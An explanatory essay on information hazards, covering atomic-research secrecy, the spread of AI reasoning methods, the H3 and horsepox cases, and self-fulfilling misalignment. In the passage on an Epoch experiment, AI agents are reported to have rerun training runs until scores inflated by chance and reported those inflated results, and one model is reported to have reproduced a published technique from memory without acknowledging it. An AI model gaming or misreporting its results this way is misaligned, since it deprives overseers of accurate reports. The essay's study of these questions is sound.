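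Fermi, Szilard and their coworkers at Columbia had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller argued for secrecy. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to hold the papers. When he heard about the French article, he thought there was no longer anything to hide. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also expected Joliot to give in if the Americans held firm, because Joliot would be sharing his results without seeing theirs.

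On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, the editor of the *Physical Review* was helping, and a group in Washington had agreed to hold back its work. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan could succeed, but drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait. The French were the main group that had not agreed.

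Joliot's team had several reasons to refuse. Joliot believed in open science. The pact was unprecedented and came, as far as the French knew, from two refugees with little standing, so they doubted that everyone would keep to it. If somebody else published first, they might lose the funding they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also expected copies passed around four countries to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. A news agency gave them another reason to publish by mistakenly reporting that the Washington group had announced the same result in February. That group had seen a different and harmless effect. On April 7 Joliot cabled his final answer, "to publish now".

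*Nature* printed the next French paper on April 22. It estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The Columbia group's estimate of two had made a chain reaction look barely possible. The French estimate made it look easier than it was, since the true figure is about 2.5. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. George Thomson warned the British government. Weart concludes that the French results prompted officially supported research in Germany and Britain, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

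It is harder to say how much time the paper saved them. Two groups at Columbia and one in Paris found the neutrons within weeks of one another, as OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, also records. Weart found that these two cities were the only places where anyone was doing this kind of experiment, which took ingenuity, a strong radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions. The discovery may therefore have been easier to hold back than the timing suggests. Fermi and the French had both assumed that laboratories everywhere were racing them, so they thought secrecy was more futile than it was.

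Still, German physicists already knew about fission, and in February an American news release had described an explosive chain reaction. The Germans had the equipment and talent to count neutrons for themselves once they thought of it. The French paper probably brought the German program forward by months rather than years, though nobody has found a way to test that.

### What secrecy kept from Germany

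After the war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to do something about secrecy. The only response, in April 1940, was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already held back a long paper which concluded that a nuclear reactor could probably work.

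A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was the obvious candidate, but it would work only if it absorbed almost none. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that it absorbed extremely few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, then made the same request, and Fermi kept the figure secret.

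Later that year Walther Bothe and a colleague made the same measurement in Germany and got it wrong, concluding that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The German program relied on heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it. Weart writes that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Another historian, Mark Walker, gives Bothe's mistake less weight. In 1941 the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle told the army's weapons office that impurities such as boron could account for the high absorption. On Walker's account, the office understood that purer graphite might work but thought heavy water would be cheaper. If so, the American figure would have confirmed something German officials had already been told, and might or might not have changed their minds about the cost. Even with a working graphite reactor, they would have been a long way from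 a bomb. Fermi's team started the first reactor in December 1942, and the United States needed another two and a half years and an enormous industrial effort to test a weapon. Secrecy about graphite quite plausibly kept Germany from building a reactor, but it is much less plausible that it kept Germany from building a bomb.

Weart also drew up a partial list of the discoveries behind the bomb. Its later entries give some idea of how often different groups made the same discovery.

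| Discovery | Date | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons | March 1939 | Two groups at Columbia, one in Paris |
| A reactor can work, given a suitable moderator | June 1939 to February 1940 | Szilard in the US, and groups in France, Germany and the Soviet Union |
| Carbon is a suitable moderator | Spring 1940 | Anderson and Fermi, US |
| A reactor can make plutonium | Spring 1940 | Turner, US |
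| Enough uranium-235 for a bomb can be separated | Spring 1940 | Frisch and Peierls, Britain |

Physicists published the neutron result at once and kept the other four secret. Judging by the list, simultaneous discovery seems to have become rarer as the work grew more specialized, but this is partly because the list omits some people who came second. In late May 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton pointed out that neutrons in a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, which he expected to fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. In July, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker described much the same route to a bomb in a report for the German army. Withholding Turner's paper therefore kept the idea from Germany for about two months.

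German scientists went the rest of the war without the correct figure for neutron absorption in graphite. Anyone with pure graphite could have measured it, but Bothe thought he already had the answer, so his colleagues had little reason to try again. A simple model of rediscovery, in which rivals make the same discovery after a certain time, leaves out the possibility that they get a wrong answer and stop looking.

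The same secret affected other countries. Soviet scientists did not seriously consider carbon at first. When France fell, members of Joliot's team escaped to England, and the British adopted the team's preference for heavy water. Weart thinks the American measurement could have changed the direction of all these groups' work. Secrecy therefore also misdirected an ally, at least for a while.

American censorship of fission research became general only after a sensitive letter appeared in print. The *Physical Review* published it on June 15, 1940. Its writers, Berkeley physicists Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, had observed the first step of the process Turner described but did not connect it with bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then got journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated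 the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers and promised their authors eventual publication with the original date. Within a few weeks it controlled everything American physicists published on fission, with no government involvement.

Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because France was collapsing as he wrote his letters, and partly because American physicists published almost everything important in one journal. It also helped that everyone he needed to restrain was willing to hold back. Competing companies, by contrast, can keep a method secret fairly easily, but they have to sell the product, which shows their rivals what it can do.

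### Reasoning models

OpenAI announced its model o1 on September 12, 2024. Before answering a question, o1 writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It also published a handful of complete chains of thought, and charts in which accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each answer. It withheld the algorithm, the training data and how it calculated rewards. It showed users only a summary of the model's chain of thought, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

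The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of a model similar to o1 on November 20, 2024, 69 days after o1. On January 20, 2025, 130 days after o1, it released R1, along with the weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. Epoch AI (2026) described R1 as closing the gap with American models that were only months older.

In the paper, DeepSeek credited o1 with being the first to improve reasoning by lengthening the chain of thought, and said that how to do this well was still an open question. DeepSeek showed how little was needed. It took its existing general model, V3, and rewarded it for giving the right final answer in the right format, without showing it worked examples or telling it how to reason. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high school students rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, and its chains of thought grew longer without anyone asking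 for this. The resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote hard-to-read answers that mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand worked examples at the start and more stages of training. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the same competition, against 79.2 for a version of o1.

DeepSeek also reported that it had tried rewarding each step separately and searching through a branching tree of possible steps, and that neither method had worked for it. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 used one or the other. Reports of failed methods can save other labs months, but companies that release only a finished product don't provide them.

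DeepSeek had published part of its method, the reinforcement learning algorithm, in a February 2024 paper on mathematics, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. On the day DeepSeek released R1, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, described a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5, which also did without step-by-step rewards and tree search. The appearance of the same simple approach at two companies on the same day suggests that the idea was already within reach of researchers.

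However, both companies had seen o1. They knew that long chains of thought worked, that reinforcement learning produced them, and roughly how good the result could be. Their simultaneous discovery may only mean that two capable groups acted on the same public information. Events before the announcement are more informative. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI researchers had made a breakthrough under the name Q*, and in July 2024 that the project had continued as Strawberry, which became o1. If those reports are right, OpenAI had a promising result for about ten months before the announcement, and no competitor released anything equivalent in that time. Two competitors did so within about four months after it.

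That comparison suggests the hint mattered, but it isn't conclusive. The other labs' general models were also improving, and reinforcement learning works much better on a strong model. DeepSeek didn't release V3 until December 2024. If its researchers had tried the same method a year earlier on a weaker model, they might have concluded that it didn't work.

OpenAI offered a third explanation in January 2025, when it told reporters it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI models. During peer review of the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published that September, DeepSeek's researchers said that they had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI, although the web pages used to train V3 would have included some text written by other companies' models. Since OpenAI hid o1's full chains of thought, DeepSeek could not have copied many of them directly, but copied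 answers might still have improved V3.

DeepSeek's publication most clearly affected people who could not have done the research themselves. Within days, a group at Berkeley reproduced the basic result for less than $30, using a small model on a number puzzle, and the company Hugging Face started an open project to rebuild the whole training process. The leading American labs presumably learned less, because they already had reasoning models or would soon have them.

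If publishing the full method in September 2024 would have put it in every lab four months earlier, and if the method made research 10 percent faster, then every later milestone would have come about 11 days sooner, according to the formula given earlier. Both inputs are guesses. The four months apply to strong labs that had already received the hint, and the wait could be much longer for a method whose existence nobody has announced.

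### When safety research helps capabilities

OpenAI and DeepSeek were trying to make their models more capable. Soares, Kosoy and Leake worried that safety researchers would make models more capable without meaning to. The language-model architecture H3 is the best documented case of this happening.

Most language models use attention, a mechanism that compares each word (or part of a word) with every earlier one. In March 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of *induction heads*, small parts of a model that use attention to continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mrs. Dursley" and later "Mrs.", an induction head finds what followed the earlier "Mrs." and raises the probability of "Dursley". Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form fairly suddenly during training, just as the model gets better at using earlier text. They did this interpretability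 research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, mainly for safety.

Attention takes much more computation on long texts, because doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size, but in 2022 they were worse at language. Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford investigated why and reported their findings that December in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*.

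"Hungry Hungry Hippos" took one of its two main tests directly from the work on induction heads, which it cited. The model reads a string of symbols in which a special marker appears once in the sequence and again at the end, and it has to produce the symbol that followed the marker the first time. Small attention models got this right every time. Two existing kinds of state space model scored 35.6 and 6.8 percent, where guessing would have scored 5 percent.

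Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models were poor at recalling particular earlier symbols and comparing them with later ones, so they designed H3 to do both. One part of each H3 layer shifts recent symbols along so the model can detect what came just before, and another stores information over long stretches. The layer multiplies their outputs together to make comparisons. H3 scored 100 percent on the induction test. On ordinary web text, it performed almost as well as an attention model, and a hybrid with two attention layers performed slightly better than the attention model.

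So the designers did use the safety researchers' finding. From the study of induction heads they took a test and a reason to believe that doing well on it mattered for language. They did not copy the mechanism, because an induction head is made of attention and H3 was meant to replace most of it.

The Stanford group might have designed H3 even without the work on induction heads, because their other main test exposed the same weakness in existing state space models. In that test, associative recall, a model reads pairs of symbols and must then give the partner of one of them. Jimmy Ba and colleagues had used it in 2016, years before anyone described induction heads. The two existing state space models scored 86 and 78 percent, and attention scored 100. With only this test, the Stanford group would have seen a moderate gap instead of an almost total failure, and they might have taken longer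 to see what was wrong or cared less about it.

A year after H3, Dao and Albert Gu built a better-known architecture, Mamba, partly on the H3 layer, and used an induction test to evaluate it. AI21 Labs and Nvidia have since released models that combine Mamba layers with attention, so Olsson's study contributed something to commercial systems. But it did so through several papers by specialists in state space models who had strong reasons to fix this weakness, and attention remained the standard choice for leading models throughout. H3 shows that safety research can contribute to capabilities, but it is a poor example of such research making a large difference.

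### Could an AI have found it?

A cleaner way to learn how hard a finding is to reach would be to hide it from capable researchers and ask them to find it. This is nearly impossible with human researchers because they read each other's work. In October 2026, Owen and Bye reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Epoch AI had tried it with AI models whose training data predated the finding.

The hidden finding was SDPO, a training technique from January 2026 that *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes. Reinforcement learning usually gives a model a single score for each attempt. If a program the model wrote fails, the score doesn't identify the faulty line, even though the computer may have printed an error message that does. SDPO adds the error message to the model's input and measures how its prediction of each word changes. It then trains the model to make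 the improved predictions without the message.

Epoch asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method better than a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye lowered the figure to 15 percent after correcting for the slowdown, and they thought even this gain came from older techniques that Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

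Both models had reported better results than these. They had rerun nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and they wrote in their notes that this would inflate their scores. The researchers had to find and remove the inflation by hand.

Epoch also tested two newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, but neither matched the paper's results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model tested by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but gave up after several bad results.

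The experiment helps show the value of a single idea because the agents had almost everything else they needed: a working codebase, thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and the earlier literature that the inventors of SDPO had started from. Sol still did not come close, and the best result came from a model that knew the answer. This suggests that ideas of this kind don't follow automatically from those resources. For any lab in a similar position, reading the paper would have been worth more than another few thousand dollars of experiments.

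But the gap between 15 percent and Astra's score doesn't measure the idea's value, because Astra is a stronger model than Sol and might have done better without having seen the paper. A proper comparison would give the same model the task with and without the idea. Epoch came closer to this when it gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and Fable 5 still fell short of the published result. The inventors evidently had skill at making the technique work that a reader doesn't get from the description. The experiment also covers only one finding, which Epoch chose after humans had made it and knew it worked. Dozens of less successful ideas from the same month might have been easier to reinvent and less valuable.

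A failure by isolated agents also doesn't mean that the field would have waited long, because thousands of researchers trying different things can find in a few weeks what one agent misses in 3,000 hours. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for RL* (Zhoutong, 2026), a blog post from that March, describes SDPO as one of three versions of the same basic approach, along with a method called OPSD and part of the training of GLM-5, a Chinese model. All three appeared within about ten weeks. Some of these groups may have read one another's work, so the three versions are weak evidence of independent discovery, but they make it unlikely that the whole field depended on one paper.

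A public programming competition provides a better measurement of an idea's size, though it doesn't measure how soon others would have had the idea. Programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, and each record builds on the last. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* uses this competition to compare deep contributions with shallow ones. One of the deep ones is Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's internal numbers during training. In October 2024 it reduced the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9 (21 percent).

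At the threefold yearly improvement mentioned earlier, a gain of that size equals about two and a half months of ordinary progress, which is a lot for one idea. This assumes that Muon helps large models as much as small ones, and the gain happens only once.

### One company waits six weeks

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says the delay is meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and denies that any incident prompted it. The case concerns one developer's own pace and not a withheld finding, but it is a rare example of a deliberate slowdown whose effect somebody has estimated.

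The AI Futures Project's strikingly small median estimate of two to three days comes from its simulation of AI progress. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes an earlier version, which predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass the best humans at almost every mental task. In such a simulation, a delay matters mainly because researchers go without help in the meantime.

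Lifland assumes that during the six-week delay, Anthropic holds up one pretraining run but continues its research and development. When the run starts, staff can use what they learned in the meantime. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the effect.

The formula for early publication gives a rough check on the estimate when applied to the postponed model instead of the finding. If a new model would make research 5 percent faster, doing without it for 42 days sets research back 42 × 0.05 / 1.05 = 2 days. For a loss of three days, the model would have to make research nearly 8 percent faster. The estimate is therefore roughly consistent with each new model being only a little more useful to researchers than the last. If the next model were expected to double the pace of research, the formula would give a loss of 21 days.

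Repeated delays have much larger effects in the same simulation. Gould and Bostock found that waiting 60 days before using each new model for research would delay superintelligence by 126 days, because every generation would start later and with weaker help. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of a company's computing power, down from 64 percent in their example, would gain about a year.

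One reader of Amodei's announcement wondered whether the pause was real. Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. In that case even two days would be too many. A second reader replied that somebody would blow the whistle on a fake pause, and a third thought that faking one would lose Anthropic trust for very little gain.

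Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the estimate of two to three days. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up almost half of it. But its competitors did not stop, so the date on which some company first builds a dangerous system might hardly change, and would not change at all if a competitor was going to build one first.

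## Where do weapon instructions, forecasts and other mixed cases fall?

Like other weapon instructions, the genome of the smallpox virus enables misuse, because someone who wanted to bring the disease back would need it. It doesn't harm the person who knows it or speed up research. A forecast that powerful AI is near can do both, because it may frighten one reader and persuade another to invest in AI.

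Five questions help to place such cases. The answers below are rough.

| | Would the hearer pay not to know? | Does the harm need a malicious user? | What can withholding do? | Who bears the harm? | What would reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A spoiler** | Often | No | Prevent it | The reader | A warning |
| **The smallpox genome** | No | Mostly, though accidents can happen | Little now, because the genome is public | Anyone who could catch smallpox | Vaccines, and control over laboratory materials |
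| **An AI training method** | No | No | Delay it | Everyone | Safety research |
| **A forecast that powerful AI is near** | Some would | No | Delay it briefly | The reader, and everyone if it speeds up a race | Advice on what to do about it |
| **A secret one must keep** | Sometimes | No | Prevent it | The keeper | Someone to talk to |

The question about paying has to be about one hearer at a time. In the earlier example of two AI labs, each lab would pay for a world in which nobody had found the new training method, but a lab whose rival already has the method would pay to learn it. A reader who loves suspense would pay not to hear the ending even if everyone else already knew it.

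### Weapon instructions and training methods

Weapon instructions and AI training methods both endanger other people without harming the person who learns them, and Yudkowsky's phrase "collectively destructive" covers both. They differ in which readers could use them to cause harm.

Suppose one person in a million would use a weapon recipe to attack people. If 1,000 virologists read it, the chance that one of them would do so is about one in a thousand. If ten million people read it, about ten of them would. Keeping the recipe among a few experts therefore removes nearly all the danger. But suppose only ten companies can afford to use a new training method. Once their experts have read it, almost all the harm follows, and ten million more readers would add little. Checking the experts' motives wouldn't help, because they would cause the harm by doing their ordinary jobs.

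Delay also has different effects for a weapon recipe and for a method that speeds up research. Suppose that a recipe, once public, carries a 0.5 percent risk of an attack each year, and that a vaccine will end the danger in ten years. Publishing the recipe now carries a total risk of about 4.9 percent. If its discoverer says nothing and somebody else publishes it six years later, the total is about 2 percent, so the delay permanently prevents about three percentage points of risk. If a method that makes AI research 5 percent faster were held back for the same six years, later milestones would be delayed by a little under three and a half months, according to the formula for early publication. Those months reduce the danger only if somebody uses them well, for example to learn how to control future AI systems.

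Information about pathogens can also do harm when nobody intends it. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* distinguishes deliberate misuse from accidental exposure and release, and describes how six people caught the first SARS virus in incidents at three laboratories in 2003 and 2004. Such accidents become more likely if many well-meaning laboratories repeat a published experiment on a dangerous virus.

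### The bird flu papers

In 2011 American officials tried to limit who could read the details of two experiments on H5N1 bird flu. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* cites figures showing that the virus had killed 340 of the 577 people with confirmed infections by January 2012. The virologist Peter Palese thought this rate overstated the danger because the count left out people with no symptoms, but other scientists defended it. The virus had not spread steadily from person to person, but two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. The teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

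The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research open to misuse, reviewed the drafts. That December its members voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts. The board recognized that the work might help people develop vaccines and treatments and monitor birds for dangerous mutations, but thought the risk of deliberate misuse outweighed these benefits. At least at first, it was less worried about accidents in laboratories that repeated the work.

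The board's chair explained that people with a legitimate need to know should still have the details, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Limiting access in this way is the natural remedy for a weapon recipe, but somebody has to decide who qualifies and make sure they don't pass the details on. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that nobody had done this before with publicly funded research already at a journal. The board also had no legal power over the journals.

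Fouchier had already told an influenza conference that the experiment had worked, and had called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Cutting the methods from his paper could no longer hide that such a virus was possible.

According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In March 2012 the board considered new versions of the papers and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing one paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend the same for the other.

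The US government then moved the decision to the funding stage. Under a 2013 framework, a proposal to make H5N1 spread between mammals had to meet seven conditions before the health department would fund it. One was that such a virus could arise naturally. Epstein considers this the most important condition, because research on a virus that would hardly ever arise naturally mainly protects people from a risk that the research itself creates. He criticizes a 2024 policy for leaving it out. Another condition was that the researchers expected to share their results broadly, so a funder who foresaw a dispute over publication had a reason to refuse the grant.

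### The horsepox paper

A laboratory can lock up a vial of virus, but it can't lock up a published description of how to make the virus. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue that information has increasingly replaced materials as the main security concern in biology, and that existing safeguards handle information badly.

After smallpox was eradicated, for example, Russia and the United States kept the only known stocks of the virus in secure storage. In January 2018, Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans reported in *PLOS ONE* that they had built a complete horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not a significant disease in humans, but the virus is closely related to smallpox. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) accept that any method for assembling horsepox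 could also produce smallpox. They conclude that locking up the stocks no longer makes smallpox secure.

The American company Tonix had funded the work at a Canadian university as a possible step toward a new smallpox vaccine. *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus* (Imperiale, 2018) weighs that benefit against the risk that someone releases smallpox into a mostly unvaccinated population. The American rules that followed the bird flu dispute applied only to government-funded research, so they could not be used to stop a project like this.

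*Horsepox* (Coyne, 2018), published in *PLOS Pathogens*, introduced four differing opinions on the horsepox paper. In one of them, *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, Thomas Inglesby argues that the paper removed uncertainties that anyone trying to make smallpox would have faced. He quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advises the World Health Organization on smallpox research, as saying that it contained things he "wouldn't know how to do". Some virologists thought the paper was no great technical advance, but Inglesby replies that even if they were right, publishing the full instructions in one place was unwise.

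Volker Thiel, who handled the paper as an editor at *PLOS ONE*, disagreed. In *Synthetic viruses* (2018), he calls the concern valid but does not think smallpox has become much more or less likely to return.

Even if Thiel is right, a small increase in risk could matter a great deal. A paper that raises the chance of an epidemic killing ten million people by one in ten thousand causes a thousand deaths on average. A vaccine that saved more people than that could justify publishing the paper. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, doubts that this one would, because he finds its scientific basis weak and its business case even weaker. DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, use the case to discuss how hard it is to forecast the risks and benefits of a discovery. The paper was already public when these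 commentaries appeared.

### Biological secrets when AI is near

Someone who expects powerful AI within five years may see less reason to guard biological information, because a dangerous finding has fewer years to do harm and AI systems may soon be able to work it out anyway. Secrecy also slows down the people trying to prevent pandemics. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* calls infohazards a major obstacle to acquiring and evaluating knowledge in biosecurity.

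A post titled "Shorter timelines don't clearly warrant less caution about infohazards" rejects the inference that caution matters less if advanced AI is coming soon, and an example shows why that inference can fail. Suppose publishing a paper would carry a 0.5 percent risk of misuse each year and would lead to a vaccine eight years from now. Over twenty years, the risk adds up to about 9.5 percent, and people get twelve years of protection. If AI makes both the danger and the vaccine obsolete in five years, the risk falls to about 2.5 percent, but the vaccine comes too late to help anyone.

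The yearly risk may also rise if AI systems can help amateurs with steps that used to require an expert, because more people could then misuse the paper. Five years at 2 percent a year carry about as much risk as twenty years at 0.5 percent. If AI will soon bring much better defenses, keeping a secret for five years may prevent the harm altogether. Short timelines do strengthen the case for publishing findings that help immediately, such as a warning that hospitals can act on this year.

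### Forecasts as hazards

The forecast that powerful AI is near can itself harm the people who hear it. In *Occupational Infohazards*, a post about her time at MIRI, Taylor (2021) notes that Yudkowsky had called talking about AI timelines "not great for one's mental health".

A reader is more likely to want to hear such a forecast if she can act on it. A student choosing between a two-year course and a ten-year one might be glad to know, even if the news is bad. Someone whose plans would stay the same would only worry, like a person who would change nothing after a genetic test.

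Taylor also recalls that people at MIRI constantly urged her to consider the dangers of publishing anything about AI, including when it might arrive, because open discussion might make it arrive sooner. For example, an investor who comes to believe that AI is near, but not that it is dangerous, has good reason to invest now. Bostrom calls this sort of effect an *ideological hazard*, in which an idea combines with other ideas to cause harm without anyone intending it.

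The same forecast might lead a legislator who already fears AI to propose stricter rules. Its effect also depends on what the person hearing it already expected. A company that expects powerful AI in three years won't hurry because someone else predicts the same, but a government that thought it had thirty years might. Since anyone can make a similar forecast from published results, withholding one delays its effects only briefly, and it leaves people who would have prepared with less time to do so.

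Bostrom's restriction to true information is hard to apply to forecasts. Nobody can check a forecast for 2030 until 2030, and a false forecast can start the same race as a true one. A false forecast can also make people less willing to believe the next warning.

### Is it dangerous to explain AI risk accurately?

In December 2022, Thane Ruthenis extended this worry from forecasts to explanations in *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*. He imagines that researchers have learned how to make an AI pursue any goal they choose, good or bad. Whoever controlled the first such AI could then decide everyone's future. Ruthenis thinks most governments and most people would choose badly, because they have never thought hard about what would be good for all sentient beings. He thinks some would want their enemies to suffer forever. He considers that worse than extinction and calls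 such risks "hyperexistential".

Ruthenis thinks an accurate explanation of AI risk includes three claims: a highly intelligent system can have any goal, intelligence brings enormous power, and human values are complicated. Someone who grasps all three may ask whose values the AI will serve, and then try to make sure it serves theirs. So Ruthenis would tell politicians and the public only that more capable AI leads to bad outcomes. He thinks this is enough to win support for regulation, and that simpler complaints, such as the anger over AI's use of artists' work, can also win it. He would explain the rest only to selected people, such as the leaders of major AI labs. He wasn't sure he should have published the post.

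Other forum members disputed nearly every step. One doubted that many people would choose such horrors, since most want good things for humanity in the abstract. Ruthenis replied that plenty of people want terrible fates for groups they hate. Another member argued that AI systems might absorb reasonably safe values from the human writing they learn from, and that people might then be unable to give them whatever goal they liked. Ruthenis agreed that he should have mentioned a version of this idea, but said that even the post introducing it had put its chance at about 10 percent.

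A third member thought that governments would notice the power of AI long before anyone finished building it and would take over the leading projects, so officials should understand the problem beforehand. Ruthenis answered that they might not have time if progress was fast enough.

This last objection is the strongest, because secrecy helps little when others will soon reach an idea on their own, and Ruthenis's three claims fit into one sentence. His remedy also requires a lot of trust. He wants a small group of altruistic people, probably from his own community, to decide the future, and he admits that this makes him feel like a supervillain. Kantrowitz's warning about insiders whose power depends on secrets applies strongly to people who expect to decide the future of humanity.

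### The burden of keeping secrets

Secrecy can also harm the people who keep secrets. Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, according to her earlier post *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. Part of her job was to think about extremely bad outcomes, including AI systems that torture people. She could seldom talk about these disturbing ideas, partly because of worries about infohazards, and she writes in *Occupational Infohazards* that this was the main problem, more than exposure to the ideas. She compares the strain to that of a spy whose secrets could put others at risk.

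By her account, MIRI told researchers not to discuss their work with one another, because those with secret projects would have had to say so. Instead, Soares was supposed to connect people with similar projects. She also says staff and donors couldn't judge whether the secrecy was necessary, because the information they needed was secret too.

As Taylor remembers one conversation, Soares told her that the pieces needed to build artificial general intelligence were probably already available. He wouldn't say what they were, because that would be dangerous, but encouraged her to work it out for herself. She found this expectation ridiculous. Soares replied that he had not meant that the pieces probably already existed, and had not thought either of them was likely to produce a workable design. Taylor still thinks her reading was reasonable at the time.

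Someone else who had spent years at MIRI and a related organization wrote that Taylor's experience was very unlike their own, but that this didn't make her account false. Her account is one person's recollection, and she names other causes of her distress besides secrecy. It also contrasts with Soares's report that researchers thought more freely at closed retreats. Both accounts may be accurate, because people at a retreat could discuss an idea with everyone in the room, whereas Taylor describes being unable to discuss ideas even with colleagues.

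A person burdened by a secret may feel better as soon as she can share it, whereas a spoiler permanently removes a reader's suspense. Taylor says she became healthier and calmer the more she was able to talk. An employer can therefore reduce the harm without giving up secrecy entirely, for instance by giving each employee a few trusted colleagues to talk to, or by setting a date after which employees may share the secret.

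### Text that AI models learn from

Developers train language models on text, much of it from the web, that includes descriptions of AI systems deceiving people or seizing power. A model may learn that this is how an AI assistant behaves, and then behave that way itself. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. The closest human counterpart in Bostrom's catalogue is the *role model hazard*, which *Types of information hazards* describes as the danger that bad role models will corrupt us. Much of the text about AI systems is fiction, which isn't an information hazard under Bostrom's definition, but a model can still learn from it.

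Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four versions of a small language model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers replaced about 9 percent of the text to remove most discussion of AI. The other two learned from ordinary text plus roughly 1 percent invented documents, such as news articles and stories, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and resisting the temptation to do so in the other.

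The researchers then gave each version 4,174 situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned (contrary to what the AI's developers intended). In one situation, based on the forecast *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The invented documents covered situations like about two-thirds of these. The researchers kept the rest out of the documents to see whether any effect would carry over. The figures show how often each version chose the misaligned action.

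| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that bad examples do harm is fairly weak. Adding them raised the figure by only six points, to about chance, and made no difference in the other situations. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the researchers removed nearly all of it, from science fiction to technical papers, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from writing about AI risk.

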